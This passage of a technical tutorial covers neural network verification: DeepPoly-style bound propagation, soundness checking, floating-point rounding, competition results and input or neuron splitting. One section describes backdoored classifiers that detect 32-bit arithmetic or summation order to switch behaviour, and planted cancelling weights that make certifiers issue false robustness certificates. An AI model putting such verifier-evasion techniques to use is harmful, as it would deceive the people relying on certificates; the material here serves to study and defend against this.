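|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.2 s | 1.5 s | 0.07 s |
| Maximum of two neurons | 0.1 s | 2.6 s | 0.07 s |
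| Product of two neurons | 0.2 s | 2.1 s | 0.13 s |
| Affine | 5.5 s | 890 s | 9.8 s |
| Max-pool | 14.7 s | 197 s | 1,396 s |

The paper reports that basic operations such as ReLU take fractions of a second to check, but they take longer for DeepPoly. The affine rule takes fifteen minutes, which is still little time because nobody has to repeat the check for each network.

ProveSound also proved the soundness of transformers from interval arithmetic, DeepZ and three other verifiers (RefineZono, Vegas and Hybrid Zonotope). It handled five activation functions that the existing verifiers didn't support, and each took 2 to 5 seconds for DeepPoly. A new design, SymPoly, leaves the slope of each ReLU's lower bound as an unknown between 0 and 1, so a single query proves the ReLU rule for every slope in that range.

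The wrong transformers that ProveSound caught all contained random bugs that Singh, Sarita and colleagues had planted. The experiments show that it can detect errors, but not how common errors are in published verifiers. Sigmoid and tanh are missing because formulas with exponentials may be undecidable. ProveSound checks the mathematical rules, not the code that implements them, so it would miss a programming error in a real verifier.

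An automatic checker also makes it safer to let a language model write the rules. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) prompts a model with the operation, a description of DeepPoly, the grammar of ConstraintFlow and two verified examples. ProveSound checks each candidate, and the next prompt includes feedback from earlier attempts. In the worked example, Llama 4 Maverick produces a sound transformer for HardSigmoid, a piecewise-linear version of the sigmoid. Singh, Sarita and colleagues had reported verifying a globally sound DeepPoly transformer for this function seven months earlier, although the paper states that the literature had none.

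### Proofs in Lean, Coq and Isabelle

Lean, Coq and Isabelle are proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines networks in Lean as graphs of operations and proves soundness as above, with a local theorem for each operation and then induction over the graph. The proofs cover interval arithmetic and CROWN-style linear bounds for selected operations, but not the whole of α,β-CROWN, which optimizes slopes and splits neurons. Instead, Lean can recheck the bounds that such a tool exports, so the tool itself doesn't have to be trusted.

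So far this approach gives less precise bounds. On 30 robustness properties of fully connected MNIST networks, the Lean implementation proved none with intervals and 6 with CROWN-style bounds, while an external α-CROWN program proved 13. The Lean runs also used ordinary machine floating-point numbers, whose behavior Lean's proof checker can't verify. Those six results therefore depend on an assumption about the hardware that isn't needed for the theorems about the rules.

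George and colleagues list earlier formal work, including a Coq library of activation functions, a verified converter that brings networks into Coq, and Isabelle tools for importing networks and proving properties of them.

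## Keeping the bounds sound in floating-point arithmetic

The soundness proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only 24 significant binary digits in the 32-bit format and 53 in the 64-bit format. Rounding a result to the nearest such number normally changes it by at most a fraction u of its size, where u is 2^−24 (about 6 × 10^−8) for 32-bit numbers and 2^−53 (about 10^−16) for 64-bit ones.

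In the ReluVal paper, Wang and colleagues give an example of how rounding can make bounds unsound. A neuron's correct bounds are [0.00000001, 0.00000002], but the arithmetic keeps only seven decimal places, so the verifier stores [0, 0]. After the next layer multiplies by 1000, the correct interval is [0.00001, 0.00002], but the verifier still has [0, 0], which contains none of the possible values.

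The example simplifies how the numbers work. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold 0.00000001, because its precision is relative to its size. Adding a small number to a much larger one is what loses digits. In 32-bit arithmetic 1 + 0.00000001 rounds to 1, so subtracting 1 leaves 0, and multiplying that by 1000 still gives 0.

Published code has failed in much the same way. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), Tobler, Syeda and Murray examined an earlier certifier that bounds how fast a network's outputs can change. On a toy network with very small weights, it computed a bound of exactly 0, which would mean the outputs never change. Their own certifier, which uses exact fractions, computed 7.2761 × 10^−12.

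### Rounding in the verifier and rounding in the network

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) separates two problems. The verifier rounds while it computes its bounds, so the bounds may be wrong even for the network in exact arithmetic. The deployed network also rounds, so it may not compute the function that the verifier analysed.

The network's rounding is harder to deal with because it depends on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is 0, but (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 is 1. The order varies between software libraries, and different fast methods for computing a convolution give different outputs, so the weights don't fully determine what the deployed program computes. Manino, Farias and colleagues warn in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) that such discrepancies are large enough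 to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce.

Back-substitution can miss these rounding errors because it cancels terms using real-number algebra. In the 12-neuron network, DeepPoly simplified (x₉ + x₁₀ + 1) − x₁₀ to x₉ + 1 and concluded that the outputs differ by at least 1. The deployed program computes the two outputs separately. If x₉ were 0 and x₁₀ were 2^24, a program using 32-bit floating-point arithmetic would round away the 1 and compute equal outputs. The problem doesn't arise in this network because x₁₀ never exceeds 2, but the real-number proof doesn't check for it.

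### Outward rounding

The basic remedy for the verifier's own errors is *outward rounding*, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the seven-decimal example, the stored interval becomes [0, 0.0000001], and multiplying by 1000 gives [0, 0.0001], a loose interval that contains the correct one. ReluVal rounds outward in 32-bit arithmetic, which Wang and colleagues found precise enough for the ACAS Xu networks.

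Rounding a symbolic bound takes more care. Suppose the lower bound is x/3, with x in [−1, 1], and the arithmetic keeps three decimal places. Rounding the coefficient down to 0.333 works for positive x, but at x = −1 it gives −0.333, which is above the correct value of −1/3 and so isn't a valid lower bound. Rounding up to 0.334 fails at x = 1.

### Coefficients stored as intervals

DeepPoly solves this by keeping the coefficient both rounded down and rounded up, as the interval [0.333, 0.334]. The lower bound at any x is the smallest value that a coefficient in this interval can give. Singh and colleagues store every coefficient and constant this way, and round outward in each operation on them.

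For an unstable ReLU, the upper line's slope u/(u − l) and constant −lu/(u − l) become intervals. The lower line's slope can stay a single number because DeepPoly uses only 0 or 1, which floating-point numbers represent exactly. Neurify's lower line is parallel to its upper line, so its slope would also have to be an interval.

Back-substitution uses the sign of a coefficient to decide which symbolic bound to substitute, and an interval may not have a definite sign. For a lower bound, the rule for a coefficient interval [w⁻, w⁺] is therefore:

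1. If w⁻ ≥ 0, substitute the neuron's symbolic lower bound.
2. If w⁺ ≤ 0, substitute its symbolic upper bound.
3. If the interval has zero strictly inside it, replace the whole term by a constant, the smallest product of a number in [w⁻, w⁺] and a number in the neuron's concrete interval [l, u].

The third case typically arises when a coefficient should have cancelled to zero but rounding has left a small interval such as [−10^−16, 10^−16]. If the neuron lies in [−2, 3], the constant is −3 × 10^−16. This constant no longer depends on the inputs, but the term it replaces was too small to matter. The same step would loosen the bound by 0.1 if the neuron could reach 10^15, so the fallback keeps the bound tight only while the concrete bounds stay moderate.

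Sigmoid and tanh need another fallback. Over a narrow input interval, rounding can change the slope of the upper line enough that it crosses the curve. Singh and colleagues say this happens frequently with small perturbations. When DeepPoly detects it, it uses constant bounds instead.

### Allowing for a different order of summation

Outward rounding can still miss what the deployed network computes. Szász (2025) illustrates this with the sum of 2^53, 1 and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic:

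| Order | Program's result | Exact sum | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 2^53) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53 + 2, 2^53 + 2] |

Every interval contains the exact sum. But if the verifier adds in the last order and the program in one of the others, the verifier's interval is a single number that the program never produces. An interval analysis that repeats the program's operations in the same order and format avoids this, because rounding to nearest always gives a result between those of rounding down and rounding up. This argument doesn't apply to back-substitution, which rearranges the whole calculation.

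GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, explicitly accounts for the order in which terms are added. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) describes how the verifier moves each term of a sum outward to the next representable number. For (1 + 1) + 2^53, this gives [2^53, 2^53 + 6], which contains the results of all three orders. This step and the use of interval coefficients together double the memory needed and more than double the number of arithmetic operations. The step also rules out standard matrix libraries, so GPUPoly has its own multiplication routine.

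Müller and colleagues state that their analysis captures the results of every execution order. The rule as they describe it doesn't achieve this for longer sums. Take 2^53 plus four ones. A verifier that adds the ones first gets a lower bound of 2^53 + 2, even after moving each term outward. A program that starts from 2^53 loses each 1 in turn and returns 2^53. (The code may widen its sums more than the paper describes, but moving each running total outward by one number as well would only raise the count needed from four ones to six.)

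The computed sum of n numbers, added in any order, differs from the exact sum by at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, a textbook error bound. Here the bound is slightly more than 4, which is enough to reach 2^53.

### Networks built to exploit the gap

In their 2025 study *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built deceptive networks that exploit differences between the arithmetic a verifier assumes and the arithmetic the deployed network uses. The networks contain backdoors, which are hidden changes in behaviour, triggered here by the computing environment instead of a special input. Each backdoor uses a small calculation to detect the environment.

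The precision detector computes d = 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. One simple way to turn d into a switch is to add a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − d), which is off in 64-bit and on in 32-bit. When the neuron is on, a large weight from it to a wrong class changes the network's answer on every image. The order detector uses sums like those in the table, whose results depend on which numbers the program adds first.

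Bounds that allow only for 64-bit rounding keep d close to 1, so they exclude the 0 that a 32-bit program computes. A verifier that relies on them can wrongly certify that the backdoor is off in the deployed network.

An order detector can fool a verifier in the same way if the verifier's interval contains only one of the two possible results, as in the last row of the table. If the interval contains both, the verifier has to allow for the backdoor being on, so it can't prove robustness even for a program whose order of operations leaves the backdoor off.

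Szász concludes that no existing neural network verifier is floating-point sound. This contradicts the documentation of *ERAN*, the toolkit from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab that includes DeepPoly. The documentation describes ERAN as sound under floating-point arithmetic except where two of its modes call an LP or MILP solver. Murray, writing after Szász, still counts DeepPoly among the verifiers that are sound for floating-point execution.

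The disagreement is partly about what it means for bounds to be sound under floating-point arithmetic. Murray assumes a known number format and standard rounding, and does not cover hardware-specific behaviour. Szász and colleagues require the bounds to hold in whatever environment the network finally runs in. The precision detector gives different results in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, so bounds that are sound for one format can be wrong for the other. A claim of floating-point soundness is therefore too strong unless it names the format.

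### What matching the format costs

The obvious fix is to analyse a 32-bit network with an allowance for 32-bit rounding. Murray measured what this does to GPUPoly on five fully connected image classifiers with eight to twelve hidden layers. EMNIST, used for two of them, extends MNIST to letters. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and GPUPoly proved robust:

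| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit rounding, lenient allowance | GPUPoly's own 32-bit mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

GPUPoly's 64-bit mode matched the first column, so allowing for 64-bit rounding lost no proofs. Its 32-bit mode proved almost nothing on four of the five networks. The middle column comes from a modified GPUPoly that computes in 64-bit arithmetic and adds an allowance for the network's 32-bit rounding. Murray deliberately made that allowance too small, to favour GPUPoly in the comparison, so the modified version isn't a sound verifier either. It still lost most of its proofs on three networks. GPUPoly adds an error term for every product in the analysis, and these terms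 compound with the network's depth and width.

Murray's own certifier bounds the difference between the outputs in exact arithmetic, then separately bounds how much rounding can change that difference anywhere in the region. If the exact difference is at least m and rounding changes it by at most δ, the deployed network's difference is at least m − δ, so the property is proved when m − δ is positive. In its most precise mode, the certifier kept at least 98.3% of its exact-arithmetic score on four networks and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. It computes m from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the outputs can change, but a lower bound from DeepPoly would be equally valid.

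### How often rounding breaks a certificate

On ordinary networks, rounding errors are usually far smaller than the margins. Murray attacked certificates issued by Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier for three normally trained 32-bit networks. A search over all 32-bit inputs found false certificates for each network, but only at radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. A search restricted to valid 8-bit images found none at the radii people normally test.

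Murray then changed the weights to add 10^6 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancel it in the output layer. This barely changes the function in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors on such large numbers can exceed the small differences that decide the class. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the deployed network classified differently. The same change to the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. The search can miss cases, so the real numbers may be higher.

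### What to check before relying on a certificate

Many verifiers don't allow for rounding at all, so this is the first thing to check. Murray lists α,β-CROWN and Marabou among the tools that assume exact arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. If a verifier does allow for rounding, its allowance has to match the number format of the deployed network, so a 64-bit analysis of a 32-bit network isn't enough, however carefully it rounds.

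A network's output can also depend on the processor, library and convolution method, because these can affect the order of operations. Some software replaces extremely small numbers with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, with no supported way to turn it off. ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, doesn't record enough of these details for a verifier to reproduce them. Manino and colleagues instead verify the network as a C program, where the operations are explicit. Murray notes, however, that the networks in their benchmark have at most 170,000 parameters and that the available program verifiers solve few of its cases.

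A user who can't verify the deployed program can still compare the proved margin with the possible rounding error. For one affine neuron with n inputs, the error from its own arithmetic is at most about

(n + 1)u(Σ |wᵢxᵢ| + |b|),

and DeepPoly's concrete bounds already limit the size of each xᵢ. With 128 inputs of size at most 10, weights of size at most 0.1 and no bias, the 32-bit error is at most about 0.001. If the inputs can reach 10^6, it can be almost 100. A full bound also has to carry forward the errors from earlier layers, but this estimate is enough to expose weights like the ones Murray planted. It is most useful for a network from an untrusted source, where large constants that cancel each other are a reason to reject the certificate.

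## Reading the result, and how much the analysis proves

The analysis proves robustness if the lower bound on fᵢ − fⱼ, the correct class's output minus a wrong class's, is positive for every wrong class j. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown".

ERAN, the toolkit from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, prints "Verified safe" when the proof succeeds. When the proof fails, ERAN searches the region for an input that the network misclassifies. It prints "Verified unsafe" if it finds one and "Failed" if it doesn't.

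The result labels in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, are easy to mix up because each specification describes a counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). "Unsat" means that no counterexample exists, so the property is proved, and "sat" means that the tool found one.

### Telling a false property from a loose bound

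The usual attack is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It starts from an input in the region, takes small steps that reduce fᵢ − fⱼ, and moves back to the region whenever a step leaves it. Every input it tries gives a value that the network really produces, so the smallest value found, p, is an upper bound on the true minimum. If b is the lower bound from the analysis, then

b ≤ true minimum ≤ p.

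The property is true if b > 0 and false if p ≤ 0. Otherwise it remains undecided, and the bound b is at most p − b below the true minimum. In the 12-neuron network, DeepPoly with slope 1 gave b = −1 for x₁₃. The input (0, 0) gives x₁₃ = 1, so the true minimum is between −1 and 1. It is in fact 1, so no attack can find a lower value, and only a better bound, such as the one from slope 0, can close the gap.

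An attack that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists. One of the 2026 benchmarks, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from PGD. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that runs PGD and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, found none of them, while the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45.

A counterexample also needs checking. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the constraints by up to a small tolerance, which in effect enlarged the input region. One tool could then prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organizers required the input to satisfy the original constraints exactly, and ran it through a fixed version of the reference software. If the output missed a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool kept its points, but the result didn't count against tools that had proved the property.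 Outside a competition, the natural check is to run the input through the deployed network, since rounding can change the result when it is this close.

### Finding out why a proof failed

The first thing to check is the gap between the bound b and zero. It should be compared with the margin m, the value of fᵢ − fⱼ at the centre of the region, because multiplying all the outputs by 10 multiplies the gap by 10 without changing any decision. The analysis would return m for a region of zero size, so m − b is the total loss from the size of the region and relaxation error. With m = 5 and b = −0.1, the loss is 5.1, and cutting it by just over 2% completes the proof. With b = −50, the loss has to fall by more than 90%, and a smaller radius may be the only realistic option. It also helps to count how many of the differences are still unproven, since only those need more work.

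The next thing to check is the share of unstable neurons, because only they introduce relaxation error. Some may be unstable only because their bounds are loose, as the ReLU after x₇ was when the analysis of the 12-neuron network used slope 1. Running a few thousand inputs from the region through the network helps to identify these neurons. If a neuron's input takes both signs, the neuron is really unstable, but if the sign never changes, it may be stable. The competition's Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable, which makes the same property harder to prove even though the network still computes the same function.

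The same sample shows where the bounds widen. We can divide the width of each neuron's computed interval by the width of its sampled range, layer by layer, and look for the first layer where this ratio jumps. With slope 0, the 12-neuron network first loses precision at x₇, which points to the relaxations just before it, at x₅ and x₆. Sampling can miss extreme values, so the ratio can overstate the looseness. But a sampled value clearly outside its interval means the verifier has a bug. ACT, another 2026 competitor, checks for this automatically.

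### DeepPoly's results in 2019

Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, leaving out any that the network misclassified. They used 13 network architectures with up to 88,500 hidden neurons and three kinds of training. "Point" networks were trained normally, PGD networks were trained on attacked images, and DiffAI networks were trained on bounds computed by abstract interpretation.

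On a small MNIST network, they compared DeepPoly with three earlier verifiers at six radii. DeepPoly was the fastest and proved the most. DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved exactly the same properties as each other, with DeepZ up to 2.5 times faster, and AI2, an older verifier with generic ReLU rules, was much less precise and slower than the rest. The other experiments compared only DeepPoly and DeepZ. These are the percentages of properties proved:

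| Network | Training | L∞ radius | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST FFNNMed | Point | 0.01 | 46 | 69 |
| MNIST FFNNBig | Point | 0.01 | 58 | 79 |
| MNIST FFNNSigmoid | PGD | 0.03 | 23 | 80 |
| MNIST FFNNTanh | PGD | 0.015 | 1 | 94 |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.1 | 97 | 97 |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.2 | 79 | 78 |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 37 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.006 | 50 | 52 |
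| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.008 | 33 | 40 |

DeepPoly's advantage was large on the fully connected networks (FFNN) and small on the convolutional ones (Conv), where it was also slower.

Singh and colleagues describe DeepPoly as "always more precise" than its three competitors on these benchmarks, but their own table contradicts this at radius 0.2, by about one image. DeepZ also proved robustness for slightly more images on a smaller DiffAI network at radii up to 0.1. This fits how the two methods choose slopes, since neither DeepZ's parallel slope nor DeepPoly's area rule is best for every neuron.

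### Why training changes the proof rate

Ordinary training optimizes for correct answers on the training images and does not penalize wide bounds. DiffAI computes bounds on the outputs over a region around each training image and adjusts the weights until even the worst outputs within those bounds are correct. Wide bounds raise the training loss, so training favors stable neurons and weights that don't amplify relaxation error. PGD training has a weaker effect because it uses only the individual inputs that the attack finds. When Singh and colleagues trained one small convolutional architecture in all three ways, both verifiers proved more on the two defended versions than on the Point version, and most on the DiffAI version.

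A low proof rate could also mean that the network isn't robust. ERAN's documentation helps to separate the two explanations by listing how many images survived an attack. The proofs come from PRIMA, a tighter successor to DeepPoly, so plain DeepPoly would probably leave more cases open. Each row covers 1,000 test images:

| Network | Training | Radius | Classified correctly | Survived the attack | Proved | Still open |
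|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 layers of 100 | ordinary | 0.026 | 947 | 820 | 428 | 392 |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 929 | 804 | 775 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | PGD | 2/255 | 631 | 613 | 483 | 130 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | certified (Wong) | 8/255 | 289 | 253 | 249 | 4 |

The attack failed on similar numbers of images for the two MNIST networks. PRIMA proved almost all of these images robust on the DiffAI network, at more than ten times the radius, but only about half on the ordinary one. Much of the shortfall on the ordinary network therefore probably comes from looseness in PRIMA's analysis, although a stronger attack might find adversarial examples for some of the 392 undecided images.

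### Proof rates that can't be compared

The last two rows also show how a proof rate depends on its denominator. ERAN divides by the number of correctly classified images, which gives 86% for the ResNet and 77% for ConvBig. Dividing by all test images reverses the order, giving 25% and 48%. The ResNet classifies few images correctly, so it is a much less useful classifier despite its higher rate by ERAN's measure.

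The radius matters just as much. DeepPoly's rate on the MNIST ConvBig network falls from 97% to 43% as the radius grows from 0.1 to 0.3, so a rate is hard to interpret without its radius. An average over networks can combine results from very different radii. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, report a mean of 74% for DeepPoly over 32 networks, compared with 23% for interval arithmetic. Even among the six networks they describe in detail, the largest radius is 2,500 times the smallest. Both methods ran on the same problems, so the gap between the means is informative, but the 74% alone is not an estimate of what DeepPoly would prove on another network.

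### Where plain analysis stands in 2025 and 2026

Current verifiers still use this kind of analysis, but the strongest ones usually combine it with other techniques. α,β-CROWN, which adds optimized slopes and splitting, won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, uses bound propagation inside a search over which ReLUs are on. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that nnenum, which mainly uses a different set representation, had added bounds similar to DeepPoly's. PyRAT, which came third in both years, instead relies on zonotopes, as DeepZ does. The libraries auto_LiRPA, IVAN and ERAN implement DeepPoly itself.

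SuperSimple's results give the best recent measure of what the analysis proves without splitting. On the main track of the 2026 competition, it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. A simple attack therefore found most of the known counterexamples, while bounds without splitting gave about a quarter as many proofs as the winner. The share varies widely between benchmarks:

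| Benchmark | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| Digit classifiers under realistic distortions | 53 | 64 |
| Sentence classifiers | 161 | 418 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0 | 139 |

The last two rows are zero partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, removed the images that plain CROWN could already prove. SuperSimple also settled nothing on several other benchmarks, so 544 understates what the analysis would prove on an unfiltered set of problems. But some of the 544 proofs may have needed α-CROWN's optimized slopes.

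Another weakness of competition counts is that a wrong proof goes unnoticed unless somebody finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool refuted any of them, but the benchmark's designers had already removed the images on which PGD attacks succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. We can't tell from the score whether ACT's result is a real advance or a bug.

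### An application to radio transmission

In some applications, a single pass is enough. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, from October 2026, analyses a neural network that reconstructs an image from a noisy radio signal. The input region contains the possible disturbances, and the property requires the average error per pixel to stay below a threshold.

The main test covered 350 cases (ten images, five noise levels and seven thresholds), with a phase error of up to 10 degrees. This error rotates every symbol in the signal by the same unknown angle. The obvious encoding gives each symbol its own box, which lets the symbols rotate independently, and DeepPoly proved only 19 cases with it. When the verifier instead treated the rotation as one shared input and computed the symbols from it, DeepPoly proved 192. The first encoding creates a dependency problem before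 the signal reaches the network, so when a proof fails, the input region is worth checking before the relaxation.

DeepPoly took about 0.10 seconds per query. α-CROWN proved the same 211 cases as DeepPoly across the two encodings, so optimizing the slopes did not add any. Interval arithmetic proved none. No method proved any case on the network with ordinary training. All 211 proofs needed extra training that limits how fast the outputs can change, and this training made the reconstructed images somewhat worse.

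The thresholds were generous, from 0.25 to 0.40. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the reported errors suggest, even the strictest allows an average error of a quarter of the brightness range. Bounds for a real radio link were tighter. Over 300 transmissions of ten images, the worst error was 0.082, and the largest certified bound was 0.128.

That agreement is encouraging, but the certificate covers fewer transmissions than it seems to. The paper's example noise region extends three standard deviations in each direction, which covers 99.7% of the noise on a single input value. The largest network receives 512 input values. If their noise is independent, all of them fall inside the region only about a quarter of the time.

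## Splitting the input or a neuron when the bounds are inconclusive

When the bounds don't prove a property and an attack doesn't refute it, the verifier can divide the problem into cases and analyse each one separately. If the cases cover the whole input region and the property holds in each, it holds everywhere. The bounds are usually tighter within a case, because fewer ReLUs are unstable and the rest have narrower input ranges. ReluVal splits the input box, while Neurify splits on the sign of a hidden neuron's input. (A verifier can also tighten the neurons' bounds by linear programming before it splits anything.)

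### ReluVal's loop

ReluVal starts with the input region as its only box and does the following for each box:

1. Bound the outputs with symbolic intervals. If the bounds prove the property, the box is finished.
2. Otherwise, run the network on a few points in the box, by default just the midpoint. If one of them violates the property, return it as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, cut one input's range in half and repeat with the two smaller boxes.

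ReluVal proves the property once every box is finished. If the loop reaches a preset limit first, ReluVal reports a timeout. The boxes are independent, so several processor cores can work on them at once.

Since a smaller box can give a looser bound, each new box should inherit the bounds of the box it came from.

ReluVal can also keep splitting after it finds a counterexample, to map where the network is safe. In one test, Wang and colleagues varied only the distance to another aircraft, from 400 to 10,000. ReluVal cut this range into 262,144 pieces and found that all the counterexamples were at distances above 6,402.36.

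### Choosing which input to bisect

The toy steering network shows why the choice of input matters. Its output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y), with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], and plain interval arithmetic bounds it by [0, 22]. One bisection gives these intervals:

| Input bisected | Lower half | Upper half | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | [1, 20] | [2, 21] | [1, 21] |
| y | [2, 16] | [6, 20] | [2, 20] |

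Bisecting y proves that the angle never exceeds 20, but bisecting x doesn't.

ReluVal uses *influence analysis* to choose which input to bisect. It computes an interval for the slope of the output with respect to each input, working backwards from the output weights. At each ReLU, it multiplies by 1 if the ReLU is on, by 0 if it is off, and by the interval [0, 1] if it is unstable. It then multiplies by the weights of the layer before, using interval arithmetic. Each input's score is its largest absolute slope times the width of its range, and ReluVal bisects the input with the highest score. In the steering network, both ReLUs are on, so the slopes are exactly 1 for x and 2 for y. The widths are 2 and 4, so the scores are 2 and 8, and ReluVal bisects y.

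The pseudocode in the ReluVal paper uses the upper end of the slope interval instead of the largest absolute value. For ReLU(x) − x with x in [−2, 1], the slope interval is [0, 1] − 1 = [−1, 0], so the pseudocode gives x a score of 0, although the output changes by 2. Using the largest absolute value gives the correct score of 3. This error can slow the search but can't make it unsound, since splitting any input gives two boxes that together cover the original one.

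### Replacing a monotone input by its endpoints

The slope interval can also make bisection unnecessary. In the last example, the slope is never positive, so the output never increases with x, and its maximum and minimum are at the ends of the input interval. The output is 2 at x = −2 and 0 at x = 1, so its range is exactly [0, 2]. ReluVal's symbolic bounds alone gave [−1, 3], and Neurify's gave [−2/3, 2].

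If the network's output is monotone in one of several inputs, ReluVal replaces the input box with two boxes, each with that input fixed at one end of its range. It then never has to bisect that input again.

For a property that compares outputs, the *difference* between them has to be monotone. Suppose o₀ = 2·ReLU(x) and o₁ = x, with x in [−1, 1]. Neither output decreases as x increases, but o₀ − o₁ is |x|, which is 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle. Checking only the ends would lead to the false conclusion that o₀ > o₁ on the whole interval.

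Wang and colleagues found that influence analysis reduced the average depth of splitting by 10.85%, compared with bisecting the inputs in a fixed order, and cut the running time by up to 96%. A small reduction in depth can save this much time because each level can double the number of boxes, so removing five levels can cut the work by 97%. The monotonicity check barely changed the depth but reduced the running time by about 17%.

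### How fast the bounds converge

Suppose we cut each input's range into N equal parts and analyse every combination of parts. For interval arithmetic, the combined output interval is wider than the true range by at most

2L·w(X)/N,

where w(X) is the width of the widest input range. L is a Lipschitz constant of the analysis, a number such that the computed output interval is never wider than L times the widest input range.

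To see why, take the small box that produces the highest upper bound. Its computed interval is at most L·w(X)/N wide and contains at least one value the network produces. The upper bound is therefore at most L·w(X)/N above the true maximum. The same argument applies to the lower bound, which gives the factor of 2. The result also holds for ReluVal, because its symbolic intervals are never wider than those of interval arithmetic.

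L depends on the method as well as the network. For the steering network, interval arithmetic gives L = 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7, although the output can change by only 1 + 2 = 3 times the width.

If a property is true with some margin to spare, enough splitting will prove it. The trouble is the number of boxes. With d inputs, there are N^d combinations, so halving the error bound takes 2^d times as many boxes. That is 32 times as many for five inputs, and 2^784 times as many for the pixels of an MNIST image. (The formula in the ReluVal paper combines only N boxes, pairing the first part of each input with the first part of every other, and so on. Those boxes cover only a diagonal of the region, so the proof needs the full grid.)

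ReluVal needs far fewer boxes in practice because it splits only the undecided ones. Even so, the number of images it proved robust on an MNIST network fell from 956 of 1,000 at radius 1 to 721 at radius 2, then quickly towards zero at larger radii.

### Neurify's directed constraint refinement

Neurify avoids this dependence on the number of inputs by splitting on hidden neurons, in a procedure that Wang and colleagues call *directed constraint refinement*:

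1. Compute the output bounds with Neurify's relaxation, and ask a linear solver whether they allow a violation anywhere in the input region. If they don't, the property is proved.
2. If they do, the solver returns an input. Run the real network on it, and if the property fails there, report a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, choose the unstable neuron with the most influence on the output, judged by a slope interval as in ReluVal.
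4. Split on the sign of that neuron's input. The ReLU is off in one case and on in the other, so neither case has to relax it.
5. Recompute the bounds for each case and give the solver two linear problems, each with the sign condition as an extra constraint. If neither allows a violation, the property is proved. Otherwise, test the returned points and split again.

The 12-neuron network from the DeepPoly paper shows what this can achieve. Its neuron x₇ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a true maximum of 2 when both inputs are in [−1, 1], but the relaxation gives 3. Now split on the sign of x₁ + x₂:

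- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU is off, and x₇ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 ≤ 2.
- If x₁ + x₂ > 0, the first ReLU is on, but the bound is still 3, so split again on x₁ − x₂. If it is negative or zero, x₇ = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. If it is positive, x₇ = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

Three cases give the exact maximum. Bisecting the inputs gets closer and closer but never reaches it:

| Split | Cases | Upper bound on x₇ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
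| Each input into 2 parts | 4 | 2.5 |
| Each input into 4 parts | 16 | 2.25 |
| Two neurons | 3 | 2 |

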